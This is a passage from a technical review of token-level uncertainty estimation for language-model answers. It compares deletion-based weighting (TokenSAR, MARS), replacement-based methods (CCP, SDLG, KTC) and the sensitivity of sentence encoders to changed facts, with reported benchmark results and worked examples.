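Medical vocabulary creates another problem for token-level deletion, because tokenisers break rare terms into many pieces. TokenSAR can give those pieces quite different weights, although they belong to one word. In *Word-Sequence Entropy*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) proposed deleting whole words and giving every token in a word the same relevance. To judge that relevance, their method compares the text with and without the word, using TokenSAR's cross-encoder and an entailment model rather than BEM, and takes the lower of the two similarity scores.

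They tested it with seven 7-billion-parameter models on five sets of medical questions, sampling five answers to each question. These are the average AUROCs over the seven models, with an answer counted as right if a sentence-similarity model scored it above 0.5 against the reference:

| Questions | Sum of surprisals | TokenSAR | Word-level weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
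| MedQA | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.542 |
| MedMCQA | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.523 |
| PubMedQA | 0.603 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
| MedQuAD | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| All five | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.595 |

Word-level weights beat TokenSAR on every dataset, but the plain sum does better than both on PubMedQA. On MedQA and MedMCQA, all three scores perform close to chance. The overall ranking is the same when correctness is judged with Rouge-L.

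It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from treating words as units, because the new method also uses a different similarity measure and handles length differently. TokenSAR divides by the total relevance, while the word-level score is usually just the sum of each surprisal times its relevance, so longer answers tend to score higher. Wang and colleagues normalised the relevances only for MedQuAD, which has much longer answers, and there the lead over TokenSAR was only 0.011, the smallest of the five. A fair test of word-level deletion would keep TokenSAR's other steps unchanged.

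Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose between sampled answers. On COVID-QA, choosing the answer with the lowest word-level uncertainty raised the accuracy of one model, Zephyr-7B-Alpha, from 19.1% to 25.5%.

### Does TokenSAR miss the answer?

Bakman and colleagues leave TokenSAR out of their AUROC comparisons. They object partly to the computation it requires and partly to how it handles an example in their appendix. The example asks, "What is the tallest building in the world?" The 38-token answer begins with "The Burj Khalifa", mentions Dubai and the sky, and ends by calling the building "a marvel of modern engineering and architecture".

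MARS gives "The Burj Khalifa" an importance of 0.8428 and every other phrase between 0.0082 and 0.0088. TokenSAR gives most tokens about 0.023, close to an equal share of 0.026. Its highest weights are 0.0725 for "engineering" and 0.0540 for "modern", while no token in the building's name gets more than 0.0319. Together, the six tokens of the name get 15% of TokenSAR's weight, and the four tokens of "modern engineering and architecture" get 19%.

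The difference between MARS and TokenSAR is smaller than it first appears. The figures for MARS must be values of u, because even a comma would have a final weight of at least 1/76, or 0.013. Averaging u with the equal share lowers the name's weight from 84% to about 50%, which is still more than three times its weight in TokenSAR.

Some of the contrast also comes from the softmax. TokenSAR's weights would be much less uniform after a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, but most of the weight would probably go to "engineering", because a softmax sharpens the differences between tokens without changing their order. The main problem here is that TokenSAR ranks the tokens in the wrong order, which BEM avoids.

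The example shows that TokenSAR can miss the words that answer a question, but not how often this happens or whether it makes wrong answers harder to detect.

A later paper from the same group tested both methods more widely, and TokenSAR did better. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, compared them on five chat or instruction-tuned models and four sets of questions, including GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. These are averages over the five models, scoring only the most likely answer:

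| Questions | Length-normalised | MARS | TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.684 |
| WebQA | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.646 |
| GSM8K | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.626 |

TokenSAR equals or beats MARS in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With Llama2-13b-chat, MARS is worse than the plain average on all four sets. Elsewhere the two methods are often close, and MARS scores slightly higher on TriviaQA with Llama2-7b-chat (0.751 to 0.747) and Llama3-8b (0.799 to 0.792). Overall, the results count against the idea that finding the words that answer the question matters most. Bias against MARS is an unlikely explanation, since two of the paper's lead authors also worked on it.

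The tests don't show why TokenSAR does better. One possibility is that MARS puts too much weight on a single phrase. If BEM picks the wrong phrase, the softmax gives it nearly half of the final weight. TokenSAR's weights are flatter, so any one mistake has less effect.

A comparison model trained to tell factually different answers apart may identify the answering word more reliably. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) retrained a sentence encoder on sets of answers that include an answer to the same question with mostly the same wording but a different fact. The training did not label which tokens mattered. In three example answers to one question, the encoder put most of the weight on the answering word and little on words about the question's topic, whether the answering word came first, last or after an unrelated opening clause.

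### From weights to a learned score

Yaldiz and colleagues also point out problems that better weights wouldn't solve. Suppose a model writes that the tallest building "might be Burj Khalifa", with a high probability for every token. The word "might" expresses doubt about the name, but a weighted sum treats the two separately, so the uncertainty estimate stays low. Masking whole phrases helps with dependencies within a phrase but not between phrases.

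Probabilities can also be biased towards certain kinds of answer. On TriviaQA, Llama2-7b-chat was about as accurate on dates as on people's names but gave dates higher probabilities. Importance weights only divide weight among the tokens within an answer, so an answer that is just a date would still look too certain next to one that is just a name.

Their alternative, LARS, replaces the formula with a small language model that takes in the question and the answer, with each token followed by a code for its probability. It is trained on answers marked right or wrong to produce a score directly. On TriviaQA with Llama2-7b-chat, LARS reached an AUROC of 0.851, ten points above MARS. A version given only the text, without probabilities, reached 0.750, about the same as MARS. This suggests that LARS partly learns which questions and answers tend to go wrong, which has little to do with the uncertainty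 of the model that generated the answer.

Unlike MARS and TokenSAR, LARS needs labelled answers, and it transfers less well to different tasks. When Yaldiz and colleagues trained it on trivia and tested it on GSM8K with Llama3-8b, it scored 0.684, below TokenSAR's 0.719. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) extends LARS to questions about images, and also accounts for how the token probabilities change when the image or the retrieved text is removed.

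*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still uses MARS itself, as one of four measures of internal confidence for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Without worked examples in the prompt, MARS had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.65 on facts from the training data and 0.48 to 0.53 on events after the models' release. But the questions were multiple-choice and the prompt asked for a single letter, so there was probably only one token to weight.

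## What changes when a token is replaced instead of deleted?

Suppose a model writes "The treaty was signed in 1648". Deleting the date leaves "The treaty was signed", which is vaguer but still true. Replacing the date with 1658 contradicts the original. Deletion measures how much meaning the answer loses without a token, while replacement tests whether the answer would have meant something different if the model had chosen its next most likely token.

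Deletion and replacement can give the same word different weights. Without "signed", the sentence no longer makes sense, so deletion gives the word a large weight. But if the only other likely candidate was "concluded", the model was unsure only about the wording, so replacement gives "signed" a small weight.

Deletion also ignores the other candidate tokens. Suppose two models both give "1648" a probability of 0.4. The first model's other candidates are different years, while the second's are months. Both models write the same sentence with the same surprisal, so TokenSAR treats the date identically, although only the first model is unsure when the treaty was signed.

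### Claim-Conditioned Probability

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues built a method around this distinction in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. Claim-Conditioned Probability, or CCP, works on one word at a time:

1. Take the ten most likely words at that position, with their probabilities. Models write pieces of words, so the method first extends each candidate to a whole word.
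2. Put each candidate in place of the written word, and cut the text off there.
3. Have an entailment model compare each altered text with the original. If the altered text implies the original, the candidate has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate is a rival answer to the same point. If it does neither, the candidate would have started a different kind of claim, and the method ignores it.
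4. Compute the share of the remaining probability that belongs to candidates with the same meaning.

As a formula, for the word at position j:

CCPⱼ = Σ P(candidates with the same meaning) / Σ P(candidates with the same meaning or a contradictory one)

The written word counts as having the same meaning as itself. CCP is 1 if no candidate contradicts it and falls as rivals become more probable. Function words such as "the" and "in", taken from a standard list, always get 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product over its words:

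claim uncertainty = 1 − CCP₁ × CCP₂ × … × CCPₙ

Here are invented probabilities for the two models at the position after "The treaty was signed in". If the treaty is the Peace of Westphalia, "October" and "Münster" would also be true continuations.

| Candidate | Entailment label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648 (written) | same meaning | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1658 | contradiction | 0.10 | 0.30 |
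| 1646 | contradiction | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| October | neither | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Münster | neither | 0.20 | 0.00 |

For model A, CCP is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. For model B, it is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 0.44. Suppose both models gave "signed" a probability of 0.6, "concluded" 0.3 and "rejected" 0.1. If the entailment model classifies "concluded" as having the same meaning as "signed", then "signed" has a CCP of 0.9. With every other word at 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.28 for model A and 1 − 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.60 for model B. Using the ordinary probabilities instead would give 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 for both.

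CCP recalculates each word's probability after merging paraphrases and discarding alternatives that change the subject. It then counts every content word equally, so strictly speaking it doesn't weight surprisal.

The entailment check runs only from the altered text to the original, so the method counts a more specific candidate as agreement and usually ignores a vaguer one. If the model wrote "art" and "painting" was a likely alternative, the method treats the two as having the same meaning. If the model wrote "painting" instead, the method should ignore "art" as an alternative.

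### How well CCP finds false claims

Fadeeva and colleagues had language models write biographies of 100 famous people and used GPT-4 to split the text into short claims. FactScore, an automatic tool that consults Wikipedia, labelled each claim as supported or not. The baselines were the product of the token probabilities, the average surprisal, the highest token entropy in the claim, and the model's own answer when asked if the claim was true. These are the AUROCs for English:

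| Model | CCP | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13b | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13b | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The margins of error are mostly 0.03 to 0.05, so no single row is decisive, but CCP leads in all four rows. It also came first on hand-labelled claims in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, though by only 0.01 for the Chinese model and for GPT-4 in Arabic.

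FactScore's labels also contain errors. They were 77.2% accurate on 100 English claims that people also checked. Scored against the human labels, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FactScore and 0.69 for the best baseline. It's striking that CCP did better than FactScore without access to Wikipedia, but the sample included only about 30 false claims.

CCP's results on individual claims are mixed. In a biography of Madonna, it highlighted an incorrect count of her Grammy awards, while using the ordinary probabilities highlighted a correct claim instead. The false claim that Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958 got an uncertainty of 0.819 (she died on 2 October). But the true claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute got 1.0, and "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators marked false, got only 0.141.

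Replacement seems to account for about half of CCP's gain over ordinary probabilities on Vicuna's biographies. The product of ordinary probabilities scored 0.60, CCP without its special rule for function words scored 0.63, and CCP with the rule scored 0.66. Applying the same rule to the ordinary probabilities didn't help (0.59), so ignoring function words seems to help only in combination with replacement. Perhaps the entailment model's outputs are erratic for words like "of", and the rule removes them. All these differences are within the margins of error.

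The paper doesn't test CCP against TokenSAR or any other deletion method, so its results can't show whether replacement works better than deletion. CCP outperformed SAR in a later comparison in *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026).

### Replacing a token and letting the model continue

CCP stops at the replaced word, while Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG) has the model write the rest of the answer again. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this matters with the question "Who proposed the theory of relativity?" and the answer "Albert Einstein did." If "Einstein" is replaced with "Schweitzer", an unsure model might carry on as if Albert Schweitzer had proposed it. A model that knows the answer might write "Albert Schweitzer didn't,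 but Albert Einstein did." Only the first continuation reveals doubt, but CCP would count "Schweitzer" as a contradiction in both cases.

SDLG has to decide which token to replace and with what. It gives an entailment model the answer paired with itself, which naturally produces a verdict of "entailment". It then calculates how the answer's token embeddings would have to change to turn the verdict into "contradiction". In mathematical terms, L is the loss for the target "contradiction", and ∇L is its gradient with respect to zᵢ, the embedding of token i. Each possible replacement of token i by token j gets three scores:

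- The attribution score, Aᵢ = ‖zᵢ ⊙ ∇L‖, estimates how strongly token i affects the verdict. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry.
- The substitution score, Sᵢⱼ = cos(zᵢ − zⱼ, ∇L), is high if moving from token i to token j pushes the verdict towards contradiction. The difference is zᵢ − zⱼ because the loss falls in the direction opposite to the gradient.
- The third score is the probability the language model gave to token j at that position. The paper calls it the "importance score", but it has nothing to do with importance weights.

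The method averages the three scores and ranks all the pairs. It makes the top-ranked replacement, discards everything after it, and has the model finish the answer. It then does the same with the next pair to get another answer, and so on. An entailment model groups the answers by meaning, and the final score is their semantic entropy.

Forcing unlikely tokens into the text would exaggerate the uncertainty, so SDLG multiplies the weight of each new answer by the probability of its forced token. If that probability is 0.02, the answer counts one-fiftieth as much as it otherwise would. This correction assumes that SDLG would have picked the same position to change no matter how the original answer had continued from there. The paper calls this a strong assumption that needs more investigation.

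In one SDLG example, a model was asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed and gave a common wrong answer, 4 July 1776. Five ordinary samples all gave the same date, so their semantic entropy would be zero. SDLG's five alternatives gave five other dates, including the correct one, 2 August. But SDLG can also produce varied alternatives when the first answer is correct. Asked what happens in real life if you walk into a wardrobe, the model first answered that you walk into a wardrobe. The alternatives included walking into another room, walking into a bedroom, and finding yourself in Narnia.

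### What SDLG gains

Aichberger and colleagues tested four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on CoQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of over 800 questions about common misconceptions. Every method used ten answers per question. They tested how well each method's score predicted whether the first answer was right, using a Rouge-L cut-off of 0.5. For TruthfulQA, which also supplies false reference answers, they subtracted the best match with a false answer from the best match with a true one. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

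| Method | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 0.615 | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| Semantic entropy, original code | 0.452 | 0.736 | 0.806 |
| Semantic entropy, corrected | 0.847 | 0.758 | 0.824 |
| SDLG | 0.921 | 0.758 | 0.831 |

SDLG beats SAR for every model on every dataset, but so does corrected semantic entropy, which doesn't replace any tokens. According to the paper, Kuhn and colleagues' code took a plain average of −log p over the groups of answers, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. For the Paris and London example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that gives 1.20 instead of the true entropy of 0.33. This correction accounts for most of the improvement on TruthfulQA.

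The fairest measure of replacement is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which is 0.074 on TruthfulQA, 0.007 on TriviaQA and zero on CoQA. (The paper lists SAR's result for the largest model on TruthfulQA as 0.517 in the main table and 0.637 in the appendix, but this doesn't affect that comparison.) On CoQA, SDLG found 74% more distinct meanings than ordinary sampling after ten answers, but it was no better at identifying wrong answers. A deliberate search for alternatives may help most on datasets like TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences and many errors are common misconceptions. I would want to see the result repeated on newer models before relying on it.

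SDLG uses less computation than ordinary sampling because it keeps the text before each replacement. The paper reports reductions of at least 15% on TruthfulQA, 21% on TriviaQA and 33% on CoQA.

### What each method detects and needs

| | Deletion (TokenSAR) | CCP | SDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Uncertainty on tokens that carry much of the meaning | Probable rivals to a word in a claim | Probable answers with a different meaning |
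| Needs from the language model | The probability of each written token | About ten candidates per position, with probabilities | Candidates with probabilities, and the ability to force a token and continue |
| Comparisons | One per token | Up to ten per content word | One scoring pass, then comparisons between whole answers |
| New text generated | None | Only enough to complete candidate words | The rest of each new answer |

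For a 40-token answer with 20 content words, TokenSAR makes 40 comparisons and CCP makes up to 200. SDLG scores all the replacements with one forward and one backward pass through the entailment model. Grouping ten answers then means checking up to 45 pairs in both directions, but generating the nine new answers usually takes the most computation.

CCP's comparisons are short, and a computer can run many at once. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an 8% increase in running time, or 3% with a smaller entailment model, excluding the time to split the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues measured a 46% increase in their setup, so the increase evidently depends a lot on the hardware and implementation.

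Access to the candidates is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI's interface gave Fadeeva and colleagues only five candidates per position, which they suggest may explain the weak result for GPT-3.5-turbo. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 and received one. When the written word is the only candidate, the numerator and denominator of the CCP formula are equal, so every word gets a CCP of 1 and every claim gets an uncertainty of zero. TokenSAR would still work because it needs only the probability of the written token.

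### Objections to replacement

Even with full access, ten candidates are a tiny part of a vocabulary, but Fadeeva and colleagues found that going from ten to five lowered the AUROC by only 0.02, and that the results levelled off at about eight. This makes sense for a very unsure model. If it gives each of 100 years a probability of 0.01, the top ten produce a CCP of 0.1 instead of 0.01, which still clearly indicates uncertainty.

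The entailment labels are harder to defend. The CCP paper treats "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" as rival values for someone's field of study, but a person can study both painting and sculpture. An entailment model that applied its definitions strictly would call them neutral, and CCP would then discard the candidates that show the language model is unsure. The researchers accept that entailment models were trained for a somewhat different purpose and need more testing across subjects. But an entailment model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million, so a larger one may not help much.

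The amount of context made more difference. CCP normally shows the entailment model only the earlier words that belong to the same claim. When the researchers removed this context, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.64. When they instead included everything in the sentence up to the word in question, it fell to 0.59, because the shared words outweighed the changed one and the model labelled too many candidates as having the same meaning. Sentence encoders have a similar weakness with changed facts.

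A replacement can also clash with the text that follows. If the original sentence went on to say that the treaty ended the Thirty Years' War, changing the date to 1748 would produce an inconsistent sentence that the model would never have written. CCP avoids this by cutting the text off at the replaced word, but it then can't account for how the sentence would have continued. SDLG avoids it by generating a new ending, so it can catch cases like the one where the model mentions Schweitzer only to reject him.

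Neither method helps much when the model is confidently wrong and has no serious alternative. Pawar and colleagues make this point about SDLG, and Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that errors in what a model has learned can look like certainty.

### Later methods

SDLG looks for answers that differ from the first one, but nothing stops two of its alternatives from repeating each other. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, deal with this by steering the choice of every token, instead of replacing one. Their adjusted score for a candidate token is

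log p(token) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The similarity is the average probability of entailment in the two directions between the unfinished answer and an earlier one. Ordinary entailment models expect complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained one to handle text that breaks off, changing about 0.3% of its parameters. Like SDLG, the method reweights the answers afterwards to correct for the steering. It found more distinct meanings from the same number of samples and matched or beat its baselines on four question-answering datasets. The price is that the entailment model has to assess candidates at every step.

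Dentan and colleagues went the other way and got rid of the entailment model. Their Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) compares candidate tokens using counts from Wikipedia. For each token, it lists the few tokens that most often appear right before or after it. Two candidates with similar lists can fill the same slot in a sentence, and the method takes this as a sign that they contradict each other. When a model writes a price of $1,699, "699" and "499" have similar neighbours and count as rivals, while "an" and "the" have different ones and count as compatible. The non-contradiction score is

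1 − (number of shared neighbours / length of the shorter list)

except that it is always 1 if one token is the beginning of the other, since the model could still add the missing part. KTC then combines these scores with the candidates' probabilities in a matrix and calculates a form of entropy from it. The result is high only if the model spreads its probability over several tokens and those tokens contradict each other.

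Synonyms also appear in similar places, so they could be mistaken for contradictions. The researchers checked 100 pairs of synonyms and report that these got much higher non-contradiction scores than merely related words. The counts still don't depend on the question or the rest of the sentence, so a given pair of tokens gets the same score wherever it appears.

The tests covered 16 models and four languages, using two collections of labelled answers. One of them, *MUCH* (2025), stores scores for 24 candidate tokens at every position, so researchers can try replacement methods without rerunning the original models. CCP had the best AUROC, with KTC slightly behind, but KTC's strongest warnings were more reliable. Up to the point where each method had flagged 20% of the false claims, precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) averaged 0.78 for KTC and 0.69 for CCP. KTC added 5.6%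 to the running time and didn't need a graphics processor.

Most of KTC's performance comes from the candidates' probabilities. The researchers also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a method's precision as it catches more of the false claims. The probabilities alone gave 0.452, the contradictions alone gave about 0.40, and combining them gave up to 0.476.

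## Do similarity models notice the words that make an answer right or wrong?

Nearly all the methods described so far use a second model to estimate how much a change to the answer matters. If that model is insensitive to the word that makes an answer wrong, the word gets a small importance weight, and the language model's uncertainty about it has little effect on the score.

### Changing only the key fact

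Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested several comparison models in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. For one test, they took correct answers to Natural Questions and had Llama-3.1-8B replace the correct fact with a plausible wrong one, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, it replaced Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace in a sentence naming the author of *The Origin of Species*. Over 1,000 such pairs, the general sentence encoder sentence-t5-large gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. After they retrained it to separate right answers from wrong ones, the mean fell to 0.45.

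Their other tests used pairs of answers that differ in other ways:

| Pair of answers | Ideal score | Comparison model | Mean score | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different key fact | Low | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same last four words, one right and one wrong | Low | Llama's own internal vectors | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | High | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
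| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | High | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | High | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The retrained encoder has a home advantage here, because its training answers also came from Llama-3.1-8B and Natural Questions, although from different questions.

The entailment model's score of 0.29 is low partly because the model is working correctly. The score averages the probability of entailment in both directions. "Charles Darwin" doesn't imply a longer answer that also gives the year of publication, so one direction should fail and the average should be at most about 0.5. Since 0.29 is well below that, the other direction seems to fail often too, perhaps because a bare name isn't a sentence.

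### From a changed fact to a missing token

These tests compare whole answers, so they don't prove that deletion gives the wrong weights. Deleting "Charles Darwin" leaves an obviously incomplete sentence, which could lower a model's similarity score even if replacing the name with a different one would barely change it.

TokenSAR's weights depend only on how the relevances compare with each other, so high similarities aren't a problem in themselves either. To know whether the weights are wrong, one would need to see what happens when an *unimportant* word in the same sentence changes, which Hoche and colleagues didn't test. TokenSAR also uses a cross-encoder instead of a sentence encoder.

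The comparison with bare reference answers is closer to deletion. Cutting "The capital of France is Paris" to "Paris" removes only words that the question already supplies. Cuts like this lowered the sentence encoder's similarity to 0.36, while changing the key fact lowered it only to 0.91. The two tests used different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general encoder treats words from the question as a large part of an answer's meaning. Deletion would then give those words a lot of weight. TokenSAR may reduce this problem by putting the question before both texts, so that the deleted words still appear in the question.

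The results for entailment models suggest a different problem. After any detail is deleted, the shortened answer no longer implies the full one, even if the question didn't ask for that detail. In the Darwin example, the year of publication could get as much weight as the author.

Deletion may also work better than the whole-answer tests suggest. People usually reverse the meaning of a sentence by changing a word or two, but they restate it by changing most of the words. Comparing reversals with restatements therefore mixes up meaning with wording, as Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks. With the usual reversals and restatements, every reversal scored closer to the original than every restatement in 13 of the 18 combinations. But when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with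 the original, the two best configurations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

Deletion is more like the second comparison because each shortened copy of an answer is missing exactly one token, so all the copies share about the same number of words with the original. An encoder that makes serious errors because of wording when it compares whole answers could still rank the deletions of a single answer sensibly.

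Whether a similarity model notices these words depends heavily on the encoder. In tests that balanced word overlap, the configuration Frias found in a working software product scored 0.54 on one task and 0.44 on the other, which is about chance. The test set had only 80 pairs in total and one annotator.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, controlled the size of the edit even more tightly. They inserted one word, either "not" or an article such as "the", at a random place in a sentence and measured how far the sentence's vector moved. They then calculated how much the similarity distributions for the two kinds of edit overlapped, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical).

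A Dutch encoder separated the two kinds of edit almost perfectly on short descriptions of job skills, with an overlap of 0.02. On Dutch web pages, its overlap was 0.09 for short sentences and 0.29 for sentences of all lengths. On English web pages, the overlap for LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 for sentences of all lengths. The importance of a single word is evidently harder to detect in a longer sentence, which is a concern for TokenSAR because its weights already tend to become more uniform in long answers.

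The same study found overlaps of at least 0.95 for an encoder based on MPNet, but this result is hard to trust because many of the similarities were close to −1, as if adding "the" had nearly reversed the meaning of the sentence. Random insertion also produces a lot of ungrammatical text, which may affect some encoders more than others.

### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

The broadest recent comparison covers 29 sentence encoders. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, made one change to the graph, and turned it back into a sentence. They then checked whether an encoder rated this altered sentence as at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. These are the shares of cases in which the encoders made that mistake:

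| Change | Encoder fooled |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Add a negation | 29% |
| Swap two roles ("the snake bites the tiger") | 21% |
| Remove a piece of content | 10% |
| Replace a word with a broader term | 9% |

Removing content is the change most like deletion, but the 10% comes from an unusual set of removals, so it is less encouraging than it looks. Li and colleagues kept only the altered sentences that an entailment model confidently labelled as contradicting the original. Leaving something out rarely produces a contradiction unless the missing piece is a word like "not".

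The sentence-t5-large encoder, which gave the Darwin and Wallace pairs a similarity of 0.91, was the best of the 29 encoders, so a poor choice of encoder doesn't explain that result.

One likely cause is similarity models' training data. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that standard similarity ratings mostly reflect whether two sentences are about the same topic and leave out negation. TokenSAR's cross-encoder learned from ratings of this kind.

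Deletion weights can rank a filler phrase above the word that decides whether a sentence is true. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, which has a similarity of 0.96 to a copy with the words "very well" added and 0.98 to a negated copy. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so deleting "very well" would give a relevance of 0.04. If the negated copy differs only by the word "not", deleting "not" would give a relevance of 0.02. This is a single example.

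Swapped roles are probably less of a problem for deletion. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory that a sentence's vector is roughly the sum of the vectors of its parts. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get similar vectors. Such an encoder can't distinguish the right sentence from the wrong one, but deletion can still give "dog" and "man" large weights in both.

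*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns more than 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.8, at about 62%, and no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers. But the task requires an encoder to work out which number satisfies a condition, and an encoder that fails at this could still detect that a number is missing.

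Frias also tested changed quantities, using the encoder from the software product. On two test sets, the AUROC for telling harmful edits from faithful rewrites was 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities or units, 0.00 and 0.13 for edits such as changing "must" to "should", and 0.43 and 0.44 for negation. Scores far below 0.5 mean that the encoder usually rated the harmful edits as closer to the original than the faithful rewrites. The harmful edits and faithful rewrites were not matched for how much wording changed, so these results are better evidence about comparing whole answers than about deletion.

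The most extreme result comes from longer passages. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared passages of about 116 words with a near-copy that changed one fact and a rewrite that kept every fact. A small general encoder rated the near-copy as more similar to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. Part of this result reflects length, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the near-copy's advantage grew as the rewrites got longer.

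### Chemical names

A comparison model may also never have learned what a technical term means. In *ChemAU*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) rejected importance weighting for chemistry because, they argue, similarity models have seen too little chemistry to judge which terms matter. They tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general sentence encoder, on two pairs of sentences containing different chemical terms, and it rated the sentences in each pair as almost identical.

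A critical difference can be as small as one letter. In one of their examples, a language model had to find how many moles there are in 80 grams of yellow prussiate of potash. It identified the compound as potassium ferricyanide instead of potassium ferrocyanide, and so used the wrong formula and molar mass.

The model also grew more confident in the wrong name as it repeated it, giving it a probability of 0.72 in the first reasoning step, 0.81 in the second and 1.00 in the third. Liu and colleagues therefore score each step by its most surprising token and apply a stricter standard to earlier steps. When a step looks doubtful, a model trained on chemistry checks it.

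They give little evidence against importance weighting. The two examples show that the failure can happen but not how often it does, and the experiments don't include SAR or MARS. The only other uncertainty score they tested was the highest surprisal without the adjustment for position.

The examples also compare two different terms, whereas deletion compares a sentence with and without a term. An encoder that can't distinguish ferricyanide from ferrocyanide may still detect that either word is missing. Replacement methods are more vulnerable to this confusion. If CCP's entailment model treated the two names as synonyms, CCP would count a serious alternative to the written name as agreeing with it, and the claim would look more certain than it should.

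Chemical names also tend to split into many tokens, so they call for the whole-word deletion that Wang and colleagues used on medical answers.

### Training an encoder on wrong answers

If general encoders miss the key fact, one remedy is to train them to notice it, but the results have been mixed. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports large improvements on negation with little loss of general performance. Adeola's retrained encoder scored the rewrite above the altered copy in only 29% of cases, up from 0.42%. It also became worse at recognising accurate summaries because it penalised omissions. Deletion weights need a model that reacts to omissions, but it must react more to a missing fact than to a missing filler word.

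Ralev and colleagues trained four encoders on sentences with negations, swapped roles and reversed spatial relations. The encoders got better at spotting negation and spatial changes, but their gains on swapped roles were less clear. They also got worse at finding relevant documents, by 8–9% for three of the encoders and 40% for the fourth. An encoder used only for importance weights doesn't need to be good at search, however.

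Hoche and colleagues trained theirs for the narrower task of telling whether two answers to the same question state the same fact. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each, and a larger model labelled every answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. For 1,720 of the questions there were at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of two right answers, a and r, and a wrong answer w to the same question. The encoder reads the question with each answer, and the loss is

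loss = max(0, cos(a, w) − cos(a, r) + 0.2)

averaged over a batch of examples. Suppose the two right answers have a similarity of 0.90 and the wrong one has a similarity of 0.85 to the first. The loss is then 0.85 − 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.15. It reaches zero once the wrong answer is at least 0.2 less similar than the right one.

The choice of wrong answers used in training matters. Wrong answers to the same question concern the same topic as the right ones and often use the same wording, so the encoder has to find the part that differs. With the untrained encoder, an uncertainty score that compares 20 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.679. Training with wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759, while training with answers to other questions instead raised it to 0.705. Training only on pairs of right answers lowered it to 0.650. The starting encoder made little difference, as six different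 ones all ended up between 0.750 and 0.759.

### Weights without deletion

The retrained encoder also provides importance weights without deleting anything. It first gives each token t its own vector, hₜ, and then averages these vectors to represent the whole text. A long vector pulls the average further in its direction than a short one. Hoche and colleagues therefore use a vector's length, written ‖hₜ‖, as a measure of the token's importance:

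wₜ = ‖hₜ‖ / Σ ‖hₛ‖, summed over every token s in the answer

The uncertainty score is

Σ wₜ × Hₜ

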